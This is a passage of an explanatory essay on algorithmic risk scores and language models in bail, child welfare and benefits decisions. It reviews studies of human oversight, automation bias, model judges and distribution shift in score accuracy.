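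Oversight rules can also misplace blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. All three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief later went on television and blamed "sloppy" work. The chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Supporters of overrides argue that the power to change a result makes an official answerable for it. Green replies that this official is usually the least powerful person involved, and that the people who chose the system should answer for choosing it.

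### Approval before use

Green proposes "institutional oversight," which an agency would have to complete before using a tool. He does not want to remove the reviewer and leave decisions to the machine.

Under Green's proposal, the agency first writes a report that justifies the tool. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. A well-tested tool can mostly make decisions that need little discretion, while people should decide alone if the decision needs a lot and the tool is doubtful. In mixed cases people should normally decide, using the tool only if research shows that it helps them. Wherever people will work with a tool, the agency has to test how well they do so. Green suggests cheap online experiments with members of the public, then laboratory tests with the staff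 themselves, then continued monitoring once the tool is in use.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their plans and respond to comments, as they already do for new regulations.

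The second stage looks weaker than the first. Elected legislators approved both the return of Arkansas's home-care formula and Louisiana's parole rule. These tools' errors harm disabled people and prisoners, who have few votes. The first stage would have done more in both states, since neither could easily have shown that its tool worked well with no one able to correct it. That stage would also be useful even if Green were only half right about human reviewers, because it requires evidence about the particular staff and the particular tool.

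### Experiments on following a score

Some of Green's evidence comes from experiments he ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they recruited several hundred people online, showed them short profiles of real defendants, and asked how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants who also saw a risk score's estimate predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the score alone. They couldn't tell which of the score's predictions or their own to doubt. The score also raised their estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones.

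Whether review helps depends on what it replaces. People did better with the score than without it, but worse than the score alone. These participants had little more information than the score used, so, by Recht's proof, they had almost no way to catch its errors. The experiment shows that people can't improve a score just by looking at it, and some real reviewers are in much the same position.

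In a larger experiment, Green and Chen (2021) had 2,140 lay participants act as officials deciding on bail or government loans. In the bail version, the score made participants more sensitive to differences in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan version, it made them more cautious, and they gave out 8.3% less aid. Predictions improved, but decisions gave more weight to avoiding risk and less to the other things officials are supposed to consider. The PSA leaves it to the judge to consider a defendant's job and family, and this result suggests that judges may give those factors less weight once they see a score.

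Experiments with public officials have produced results more favorable to human reviewers. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' jobs, with advice that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. If people defer to machines in particular, participants should have followed the algorithm more often than the expert. They did not do so in the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, or in the third, with 1,345 civil servants.

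The second experiment did show that people followed advice from either source more readily when it fitted an ethnic stereotype. The civil servants didn't do this. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect they were more wary because they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities, relying in part on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The experiments can't show that officials catch errors, though, because participants may have trusted both advisers too much.

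Training may reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy were less prone to it than members of the general public. Cadets and officers differ from the public in many ways besides training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to training. The paper also warns that measures that reduce automation bias may do nothing to reduce algorithm aversion, the habit of ignoring a tool, often after seeing it make a mistake.

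### Two scores for the same applicant

Laboratory participants know that nobody's future is at stake. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied real decisions at a highly selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had stopped requiring test scores. For each applicant, it gave admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 that estimated the chance of admission from the rest of the application.

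The researchers built two versions of the score with the same method and inputs, but trained one on a single year of past applications and the other on two. The versions were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and the average difference was about 1.5 points. For each applicant, officers saw one version, chosen at random. This let the researchers measure the effect of an arbitrary difference in scores without giving anyone a score they knew to be worse.

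The two scores differed for 14,305 applicants. The university admitted about 4.4% of them when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when officers saw the lower one. That gap of 0.42 percentage points could easily be chance, and it did not grow steadily with the difference between the scores. Lee and colleagues conclude that the arbitrary differences mostly did not affect these experts' decisions. However, their margin of error extends to about one percentage point, which is a quarter of an applicant's chances when only 4% get in. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of luck but not a moderate one.

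The study also can't show why the effect was small. The officers may have paid the score little attention, or they may have used it while sensibly discounting differences of a point or two. Applicants with higher displayed scores were admitted more often, but this would have happened even if nobody had looked at the scores, because the models had learned to predict the university's own choices. If the officers ignored the score, they avoided its errors but also got no help from it.

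Neither score contained an error that an officer could have found. Reviewers may do worse when the errors are real. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. If that result is typical, Green is right that human review gives false assurance.

### The hotline with the wrong scores

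The strongest evidence against Green comes from the Pennsylvania child welfare tool that supplied some of his 41 documents. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. A call worker and a supervisor decide whether to "screen in" each report, that is, send someone to investigate the family. Since August 2016 they have used a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. One of its two models predicts whether someone will report the child again, and the other predicts whether the child will end up in foster care. Each gives a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the report. If a foster care score reaches 18, the tool labels the report a mandatory screen-in, and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop it.

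For roughly the first year and a half, some of the tool's scores were wrong. A fault made some queries to county databases return zero, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the scores the tool should have shown for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores it did show.

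Reports with the same displayed score had very different chances of being investigated depending on whether the score was right, which would not have happened if workers had simply followed the screen. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations mostly supported these decisions. More than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, staff screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the foster care score was more than 12 points too low.

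Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of the reports labeled mandatory and 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake, so a false alarm still usually led to an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges showed the opposite pattern. They tended to discount recommendations that were too high but often followed those that were too low for violent offenses.

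In a follow-up study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) compared similar reports by adjusting for the month, the worker who took the call and the type of allegation. Among reports with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score had been too low as when it had been right. If workers had only been correcting for the fault, they would have treated the two groups alike. The affected reports were probably more worrying to begin with, in ways that even the correct score missed. The researchers acknowledge that the fault did not affect reports at random, which is the main weakness of the hotline evidence. Some of the difference between 60% and 30% may reflect what callers said rather than workers' doubts about the score.

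The follow-up also found that the mandatory label itself influenced decisions to investigate. Other things being equal, omitting the label from a report that should have had it lowered the odds of an investigation by about a fifth, and adding it by mistake roughly doubled them, though the second estimate is imprecise. Fogliato and colleagues describe this as a slight tendency toward automation bias.

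Staff did take the tool into account. After they began using it, the share of reports screened in rose from 65% to 77% among those whose correct score qualified for the mandatory label, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. The share of investigations that led to services for the family rose from 14% to 17%.

Green mentions the hotline in half a sentence and contrasts it with a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse. The hotline case deserves more attention, because researchers seldom get to watch trained staff make real decisions with scores that turn out to be wrong. But this kind of error was easy to catch, because the tool was missing facts that workers could look up on another screen. Workers would have had no such clue if the tool had been designed to predict the wrong thing, as the health care tool was, predicting spending instead of illness.

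### What the same workers did to the racial gap

Two other analyses estimated what would have happened in Allegheny County without the workers. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) considered a hypothetical rule that would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. They first reported that this rule would have screened in Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children, compared with an actual gap of nine points. The county then sent better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published corrected figures.

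| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (imagined) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The workers kept the racial gap in investigations about where it had been before the tool arrived, and relying on the tool alone would have more than doubled it. Relying on the tool alone would also have led to investigations of many more families of both races, which may account for some of the increase. But if only children with the mandatory label had been investigated, far fewer families would have been investigated than under the workers, and the gap would still have been 11.7 points.

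A gap between groups doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because children in one group may be in more danger. Comparing accuracy doesn't settle the question here. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right more often than the workers, by 51.0% to 46.5%, but in the corrected one, the workers were ahead by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either is more accurate. The measure was also unreliable, because it counts a decision as right according to whether someone reports the child again or the child enters foster care, and an investigation can change both.

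The workers may also have been answering a different question from the one the tool was built to answer. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a GroupLens post about the research, one of the researchers describes a worker who checked a family's criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". An old prison term may well help to predict foster care, as Meehl would have argued, but the worker was judging whether the child was in trouble now, while the tool was estimating what would happen over the next two years. Whether to count the override as a correction depends on which of these the county wants to know.

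Other studies are more favorable to the tool. Fogliato and colleagues found that introducing it did not change the racial gap, but Rittenhouse (2026), studying the tool's introduction in the same county, found that it reduced the gap both in screening and in how often children were removed from home. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a score reduced the excess of investigations of Black children among those with low scores. A low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-scoring children rather than with a stereotype.

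### When review works

The hotline staff had advantages that Green and Chen's participants lacked. They heard or read what the caller had said, could search the county's records themselves, and had learned the job before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired since then, who have never decided without a score, will do as well. A bail judge who depends on a short report is in a much worse position, and may not see the tool's original output. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people in the pretrial system and found that officers sometimes alter a score's inputs or its recommendation before the judge sees it.

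The time reviewers have and the order in which they work also matter. According to Cheng and colleagues, the hotline's caseworkers gathered information and made a recommendation before they ran the tool. Green himself lists this as one of the few promising fixes, since some experiments found that people used advice better when they had to give a preliminary answer first. Time pressure tends to increase automation bias. A reviewer who has five minutes and sees a score at the top of the page will probably start from the score.

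Reviewers also need real authority to overrule the tool, which takes more than formal permission. Hotline supervisors could overrule a mandatory label if they documented their reasons, and they often did, but the effect of the mistaken labels suggests that even this small requirement changed some decisions. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed staff at the same agency and found that pressure from the organization affected how much they relied on the tool. Supervisors who expect to be blamed for a bad override but not for a bad score have good reason to accept the score.

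The hotline lacked feedback. Workers overrode wrong scores for over a year, but the fault remained. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have noticed it if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, because a worker would have seen a zero where the county's records showed several earlier cases. They also think staff might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records, letting more wrong scores through. The county could have looked for the fault without that risk, because its files recorded which reports staff had investigated despite a low score and which of those families went on to receive services.

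## The view that systems able to read the whole case file can close the gap

Allegheny County's call workers could overrule a wrong score because they knew what the caller had said and could search the family's records themselves. Some lawyers and computer scientists think a machine can now do this reading. They say older tools missed things because staff had to reduce each case to a few coded answers. A large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language, can read a police report, a hearing transcript or a hospital's letter without that coding. Officials can also ask it to apply a standard, such as "a serious risk that the defendant will not return", whereas older tools needed a list of points.

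Tom Weller's case shows the appeal of this view. If the hospital's discharge letter is in the file, the system can use it even if nobody foresaw hospital stays or created a field for them. A language model also offers a way around Meehl's problem that broken legs are too rare in the data to be given a weight, because the text it learned from contains plenty about what people with broken legs can and cannot do.

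### A command for every situation

The most ambitious version of the idea predates today's models. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the law professors Casey and Niblett predicted a new form of law they call the micro-directive. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would turn it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios".

A legislature might want to reduce road deaths without making journeys much longer. A fixed limit of 65 does not adjust for the weather, and a rule to "drive safely" leaves drivers to guess what a court would consider safe. Under a micro-directive, the dashboard would show a speed limit calculated for the road and the current weather. In a 2019 essay, Casey and Niblett add that such commands could change in real time with a person's circumstances. Niblett discloses in the essay that he cofounded Blue J Legal, a start-up that applies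 machine learning to law.

The catalog can be complete only if the goal is fully specified. A machine might estimate how many missed hearings a county would prevent by detaining the mother of a week-old baby and others like her. It can't work out how many missed hearings justify separating one mother from her baby unless somebody sets that number, and, as Hart pointed out, legislatures often haven't decided. Whoever sets up the software would then make the choice, as the West Point students did when they wrote the speeding programs.

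In *The death of law?*, Endicott and Yeung (2021) question how personalized commands fit with the rule of law. One difficulty is that a driver can look up a speed limit of 65 and complain to a representative about it, but nobody can read, or campaign against, a catalog with a separate limit for every journey.

### What the Harris County data left out

How much a system that reads the whole case file could add depends on what the coded data leave out, which can be roughly measured using Harris County's bail records. Manchanda and colleagues found that no good simple model fitted about 18% of the magistrates' rulings, or roughly 4,000 of 22,361.

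The researchers read the records of 100 of these cases. On one form, someone had ticked several boxes for the type of bond, so the data showed a release that the magistrate's comments argued against. In another case, the defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, which the county's data did not show. Two other cases had the same charge, misdemeanor assault on a family member. In the first, the defendant had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle, and the magistrate released him without requiring payment. In the second, the defendant had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child, and the magistrate required payment.

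These gaps need different remedies. A county can catch a wrongly ticked box by checking its forms, and it can learn about custody elsewhere by linking databases. Neither remedy requires a language model, though a model that read the comments might detect that they contradict the box. The severity of an assault is harder to capture without reading the account, but a court could add a field for it.

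A program would also have to get the information before the magistrate does. Magistrates wrote these reasons after hearing both sides, so the reasons record what a person has already found out and decided. To advise the magistrate or take over the decision, a program would need the police account and a transcript of the hearing, and someone at the hearing would still have to ask why the defendant missed court.

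The 18% measures how often something outside the data seems to have influenced a magistrate, whether or not it should have. The New York bail study suggests that many such details don't improve predictions. Most hearing records probably contain some detail that a data set lacks, so it would be useful to read 100 ordinary rulings in the same way and see how often similar details appear.

People who favor machine judges can point to how often the magistrates disagreed on similar cases. With a single program for everyone, the outcome would no longer depend on which magistrate heard the case. Some of the disagreement may be justified, because the researchers matched cases on recorded facts, and the two assaults above could have counted as similar. The magistrates also saw somewhat different cases, since a classifier could identify the magistrate from the facts of a case 12.7% of the time, against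 4.8% by chance. But hidden differences between matched cases should also make magistrates agree less often with their own rulings. Magistrates agreed with themselves 76% of the time and with each other about 55% of the time, so much of the gap probably comes from the magistrates themselves.

### Models in the judge's seat

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the case materials made the defendant look sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, which was also how law students had responded. Prompts meant to make the model decide more like the judges had little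 success.

Posner and Saran ask whether this made the model a better or worse judge. If a defendant's sympathetic personal story has no bearing on the appeal, a judge is legally required to ignore it. Weller's hospital stay also makes him more sympathetic, but it does bear on whether he will come back to court. The experiment can't show whether a program ignores only irrelevant facts or every fact not listed in the law.

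Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a question with a right answer. According to *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech technology magazine Computertrends, the researchers had models decide which state's law governs a road accident, as 61 federal judges had done in an earlier study. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favored the more sympathetic party. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and the older GPT-4.1 scored 50%.

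Posner and Saran defend the judges, arguing that a judge has some latitude where the law sets a standard, and that what looks like inconsistency may be an effort to avoid an unjust result. That can't excuse all of the 48%, because some of the judges made factual or legal mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. Posner still doubted that consistency is enough, since law students are consistent too, and asked the audience whether they would want students as judges.

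The jump from 50% to 100% shows how quickly results go out of date. Current models can read hundreds of pages at once, including scanned forms, and courts already use them for this. In *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Wu describes a 2026 survey in which more than 60% of 112 federal judges had used an AI tool in their work at least once, and about 22% used one daily or weekly. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey study, gives an AI tool the filings before a hearing and gets a timeline that would take a law clerk 30 to 60 minutes to produce. He also sometimes has a model draft a ruling, but only after he has decided the case.

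Poor results from older models are weak evidence about what a court could use now. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and averaged 72% on factual correctness and below 40% on legal reasoning. The examiners also observed that GPT-4.1's answers looked so much like real judicial documents that a non-expert could have taken them for professional work. That observation may stay relevant longer than the scores.

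*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) measured this problem with newer models and cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Human readers scored how comprehensive the models' reasoning was, and the researchers checked whether each predicted outcome matched the court's. Over 60 pieces of reasoning, the correlation between comprehensiveness and matching the court was 0.08. A sample of 60 could miss a modest link, and the court's answer can be disputed. Still, a judge who receives a thorough, well-organized draft shouldn't treat its quality as a sign that the result is right.

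### Standards without a right answer

The view's boldest claim is that models can handle standards, which often have no correct answer, unlike the question of which state's law applies. Supporters rely heavily on evidence that models agree with one another. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that people disagreed with one another much more than models did, even when the models came from different families and the researchers varied their settings and instructions.

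Models can also agree on an answer that differs from people's. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models for the legally reasonable amount of 25 things and compared the answers with those of 500 people, about half of whom gave a reasonable amount and the rest an ideal one. The models' answers usually fell within the human range but clustered much more tightly, and on some questions their typical answer was far from the human one.

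| Reasonable amount of | People (median) | Models (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models lean toward government and corporations. They also find that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of older, white, male and more educated respondents.

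A less political explanation for some of the gap is that the models may have been repeating a legal deadline that most of the public doesn't know, since US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home, nearly all the models answered 24 hours, a figure that appears in several states' laws. Either way, they gave a rule when the question called for a judgment. The researchers told them not to reason and gave them no facts about any particular landlord or detainee, so the study can't show what the models would do with a full case file.

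In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism and ADHD to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each had to rate how well the person functioned and then decide, as Polish disability boards do, whether the person needs constant or long-term help because they can't meet their "basic life needs" alone. A yes from a board can bring a family substantial support.

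The physicians and psychologists rated functioning about equally, but the psychologists granted support in an average of 5.4 of their ten cases and the physicians in 3.7. Interviews suggested that this was because most psychologists counted communication and relationships among basic life needs, while most physicians meant things like eating, dressing and getting out of bed. The models granted support about as often as the physicians, and most defined basic life needs the same way the physicians did.

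The regulation leaves the meaning of "basic life needs" open, and the models settled on the physicians' reading. On a real board, a psychologist can argue with a physician about what the words mean. A program that applied the physicians' reading to everyone would be consistent, but it would turn down autistic people whose difficulties are mainly with communication, without anyone having decided that it should. An agency could write the broader reading into its instructions, but the researchers gave the models only the task, so the study doesn't show how well that would work.

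Wodziński and colleagues also found no significant relationship between ratings of functioning and decisions about support, among either the experts or the models. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a real relationship. Rearranging a description or attaching a sadder photograph made no significant difference to either group, though the researchers concede that these changes may have been too subtle.

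### Reading files from real agencies

Real files are longer and messier than a researcher's case description. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested language models on records from a large Canadian child welfare agency, which writes a plan of goals for each family and then keeps day-to-day notes. The models were good at tracing themes through a case over time, but they could not correctly identify which notes contained information about the family's goals, and they had more trouble as cases became more complex. This counts against the view, because a short list of coded facts leaves out the most in complex cases.

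*Street-Level AI* (2025) had language models rank homeless households for help and compared the rankings with a standard questionnaire score. For single adults, the questionnaire predicted who received intensive services with an AUC of 0.69. Two rankings by Meta's Llama reached 0.62, and two by DeepSeek-R1 were barely better than guessing. For families and young people, neither the questionnaire nor the models did much better than chance. The comparison favors the questionnaire, because caseworkers were supposed to use its score when they allocated places. It also tests how well each method predicts who got help, which may differ from who needed it most.

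Reading everything also exposes a program to facts that should make no difference. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's symbols, a program that gains access to U also gains access to some of ε. The judge's background can't affect a PSA score, because it isn't one of the nine facts the PSA uses. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 15 models and found significant bias in 14 of them, even when the setting that controls random variation was zero. Characteristics of the judge were among the details that most often shifted the results.

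### Rulebooks written for models

An agency that asked a model to apply a standard would probably add written guidance on what the standard means. AI companies already write similar guidance, called model specifications, which sets out how their models should behave and which values should come first. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for holes in these documents by generating more than 300,000 scenarios, each of which forced a choice between values, and giving them to twelve models.

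Some principles contradicted each other, some passages could be read in more than one way, and others were too general to separate a good answer from a poor one. Where the models disagreed most, they broke the specification 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere.

Bail guidance could easily contain the same faults. Suppose a county tells a model to give weight to a defendant's family ties and to be especially cautious about domestic violence. These instructions conflict when the alleged victim is a family member. If the guidance doesn't settle the conflict, the result will depend on the model, and the researchers found that model families consistently differ in which values they prioritize. A defendant's chances of release would then depend on which company won the county's contract, much as they depend on the magistrate in Harris County.

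The method could help a county find such conflicts before anyone's liberty depends on them, much as a solver can find ambiguities in European provisions written as code. But it detects problems only when the models disagree. Models that learned from much of the same text can make the same mistake, as they may have done with the 90 days, and the method would then miss it.

### Facts that never reach the file

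*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) proposes a modest role for a model in the US food-benefits program. After a caseworker makes a preliminary decision, the model would read the documents in the file and check the decision against the state's written policy. A human reviewer would examine anything the model flagged and return confirmed errors to the caseworker. The task should suit a model well, since the policy is written down and the evidence is in the file.

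The study is a simulation that assumes the model can't detect income from a job the applicant never disclosed, because the documents would rarely hint at it. The researchers note that a high estimated risk of error can be a sign that the documents leave something out. An old-fashioned statistical score might therefore flag a file that looks complete to a careful reader, because similar files have often turned out to be incomplete.

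A program could also ask Weller why he missed the hearing and whether he has a letter to prove it. His answers would add facts that a form has no room for, but staff can't check such explanations in time, which is why the PSA's designers left them out.

### How much a new fact should count

Once a fact is in the file, the program has to give it a weight. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), by the law professor Yonathan Arbel, repeated three experiments on how ordinary people judge legal questions, using more than 10,000 simulated judgments. The models reproduced some distinctive human habits, such as rating hidden fees in a contract as more enforceable than fair. But they were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each matters.

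For a true broken leg, the exact weight hardly matters, because any sensible value gives the same answer. Weller's case is more typical. Giving the hospital letter half its possible weight puts his chance of appearing at 73%, midway between New Mexico's rates with and without the missed hearing. If a county reserved the lightest supervision for people with at least a 75% chance, his level of supervision would depend on the exact weight given to the letter, which no one has the data to estimate.

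Meehl's test for clinicians would work here too. A court could record the PSA's prediction and the model's for each defendant before the outcome is known, then see which was closer in the cases where they differed. Patel's and Posner's experiments can't replace this test because they compare models with people or with legal rules and don't measure whether defendants came back to court.

### Whether people would accept the decision

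People may not want a machine to judge them even if it is accurate. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) cites research in which the public generally rated judges who relied on their own expertise more favorably than those who relied on AI, though attitudes varied between racial groups.

Posner argued in the lecture that a model can't reliably explain itself. It can produce a plausible legal argument, but nobody knows whether that argument led to the result. Human judges also give reasons after the fact, and Posner believes that their published reasons often differ from the ones that moved them. In close cases, Posner prefers a human judge regardless of accuracy: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes the related argument that a computer can put words on a page, but supporters haven't explained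 what makes those words a legitimate interpretation of a legal text.

Supporters reply that people can choose to have a machine decide their case. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) promotes automated arbitration of private disputes as predictable, efficient and very cheap. The legal writer David Lat says in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* that he would have let a "judge-bot" decide a traffic ticket immediately rather than wait months for a hearing. He suggests that courts try this in minor cases if everyone consents and can appeal to a human judge.

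Consent means less in high-stakes cases. Someone in jail who can have a machine's ruling tonight or a judge's on Monday isn't choosing freely, and an older person who can't get home care without an assessment has no choice. The right of appeal would carry over better, provided the judge hearing the appeal looks at the case afresh and doesn't just check whether the machine's opinion is well argued.

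## What happens to a score when people, laws or places change

A risk score can reflect only the cases used to develop it. As Recht notes, the statistical argument for rules assumes that the future will resemble the past. That assumption is weaker when a court adopts a score built elsewhere or a legislature changes how bail works.

Researchers call the difference between old and new cases distribution shift. To define it exactly, let x stand for a person's recorded facts, and let y be 1 if the person misses court and 0 if not. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the share of cases with each combination of facts and outcome. Distribution shift means that this joint distribution differs between the cases on which the developers built the score and the cases a court now decides. Probability theory allows two ways of writing it:

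P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) describes the mix of people, and P(y) is the base rate of missed hearings. The score estimates P(y | x), the chance that people with facts x miss court. P(x | y) describes the records of people who miss court and of those who appear.

If only the mix of people changes, each score keeps its meaning. Bernalillo County, New Mexico, uses the PSA only in felony cases, while most places also score people charged with misdemeanors (Severson and Ferguson, 2024, *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*). As long as people with the same record behave alike in both settings, a score of 4 will correspond to the same rate of missed hearings in both. The AUC can still fall a long way. Suppose a court releases 1,000 people whose true risk is 30% and 1,000 whose true risk is 10%, and the first group all have a higher score than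 the second. The AUC is 0.66. In a court that releases 1,900 people at 30% risk and 100 at 10%, it is 0.52, barely better than guessing. Every prediction is as accurate as before, but the AUC is lower because most of the people released now have the same risk.

If only the base rate changes, more or fewer people miss court, but those who miss it have the same kinds of records as before, and so do those who appear. The AUC then stays exactly the same, because it compares the scores of those two groups. The predicted probabilities are now wrong, but one correction fixes them all:

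new odds = old odds × (new overall odds ÷ old overall odds)

If the overall rate falls from 20% to 10%, the overall odds fall from 1/4 to 1/9, so everyone's odds fall to 4/9 of their old value. A 30% prediction becomes about 16%, and a 10% prediction becomes about 5%.

A changed link between facts and outcomes is harder to repair. If a county starts to offer free rides to court, past missed hearings may become a much weaker predictor for people who had no car but remain as strong a predictor for everyone else. P(y | x) then changes by different amounts for different people, so the score can rank people in the wrong order, and no single correction will fix the ranking.

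Court-date reminders can make a score wrong in a way that can't be detected from its AUC. Suppose that text messages halve missed hearings in both of the court's groups of 1,000.

| | People | Missed court before reminders | Missed court after reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 150 (15%) |
| Lower score | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |

A score that used to correspond to a 30% risk of missing court now corresponds to 15%. The higher-scoring group is still the riskier one and still contains three-quarters of the people who miss court. The AUC falls only from 0.66 to 0.64, a drop that researchers with a few thousand cases could easily mistake for chance. Strictly, the link between x and y has changed, since P(y | x) has halved, but the change is so even that its effect is close to that of a lower base rate.

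Suppose the county requires check-ins for anyone with at least a 20% chance of missing court but still relies on the old rates. It will supervise 1,000 people who no longer meet its standard, 850 of whom would come to court with only a text message.

### Scores in new places

Most published evidence on risk scores consists of AUCs, so it gives little information about errors like this one. Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and judged their accuracy acceptable. The AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The review covers work available by December 2018, so it can't show how well the tools have worked since then.

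Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, reviewed 36 validation studies of tools that courts commonly use at sentencing, covering almost 600,000 people. Small studies and studies by a tool's own developers tended to report better results, so the reviewers focused on independent studies of more than 500 people. The AUCs in that group ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Results varied even for a single tool. The LSI-R, which is widely used for prisoners and people on probation, had AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69 in six studies, five American and one Australian. Distribution shift can't explain all of that spread, because the studies followed people for between one and nearly four years and counted different outcomes, including arrests, convictions and returns to prison.

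Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration. Both examined Static-99, which estimates the risk that men convicted of a sexual offense will commit another. In a study of 17,455 men, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many new arrests as there were. In a study of 475 men released from California prisons, the ratio was 1.3, though the study was too small to rule out perfect agreement.

Severson and colleagues compared two New Mexico judicial districts under the same state law, the First, which includes Santa Fe, and the Thirteenth, which covers three other counties. The score's AUC for predicting missed court dates was 0.704 in one and 0.700 in the other. But 65.0% of released defendants in the First District made their court dates, compared with 78.9% in the Thirteenth.

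Differences in people's scores explain part of this gap. The average failure-to-appear score was 3.15 in the First District and 2.66 in the Thirteenth, and each extra point goes with a drop of about eight to ten percentage points in the appearance rate. The difference in scores therefore accounts for roughly four or five of the 14 points. The rest must come from something the score leaves out, such as how many hearings each court schedules or how easy it is to get there. A single statewide table would therefore overstate appearance rates in the First District and understate them in the Thirteenth.

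A score's ranking of people by risk can also fail to carry over to a new place. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) recommended in *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* that the county limit its use of the failure-to-appear score when deciding what services to offer. Their full report, Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), explains that the score did not separate people at higher risk of missing court from those at lower risk. The new-arrest score did better. Both scores predicted outcomes better for white people than for Native American people.

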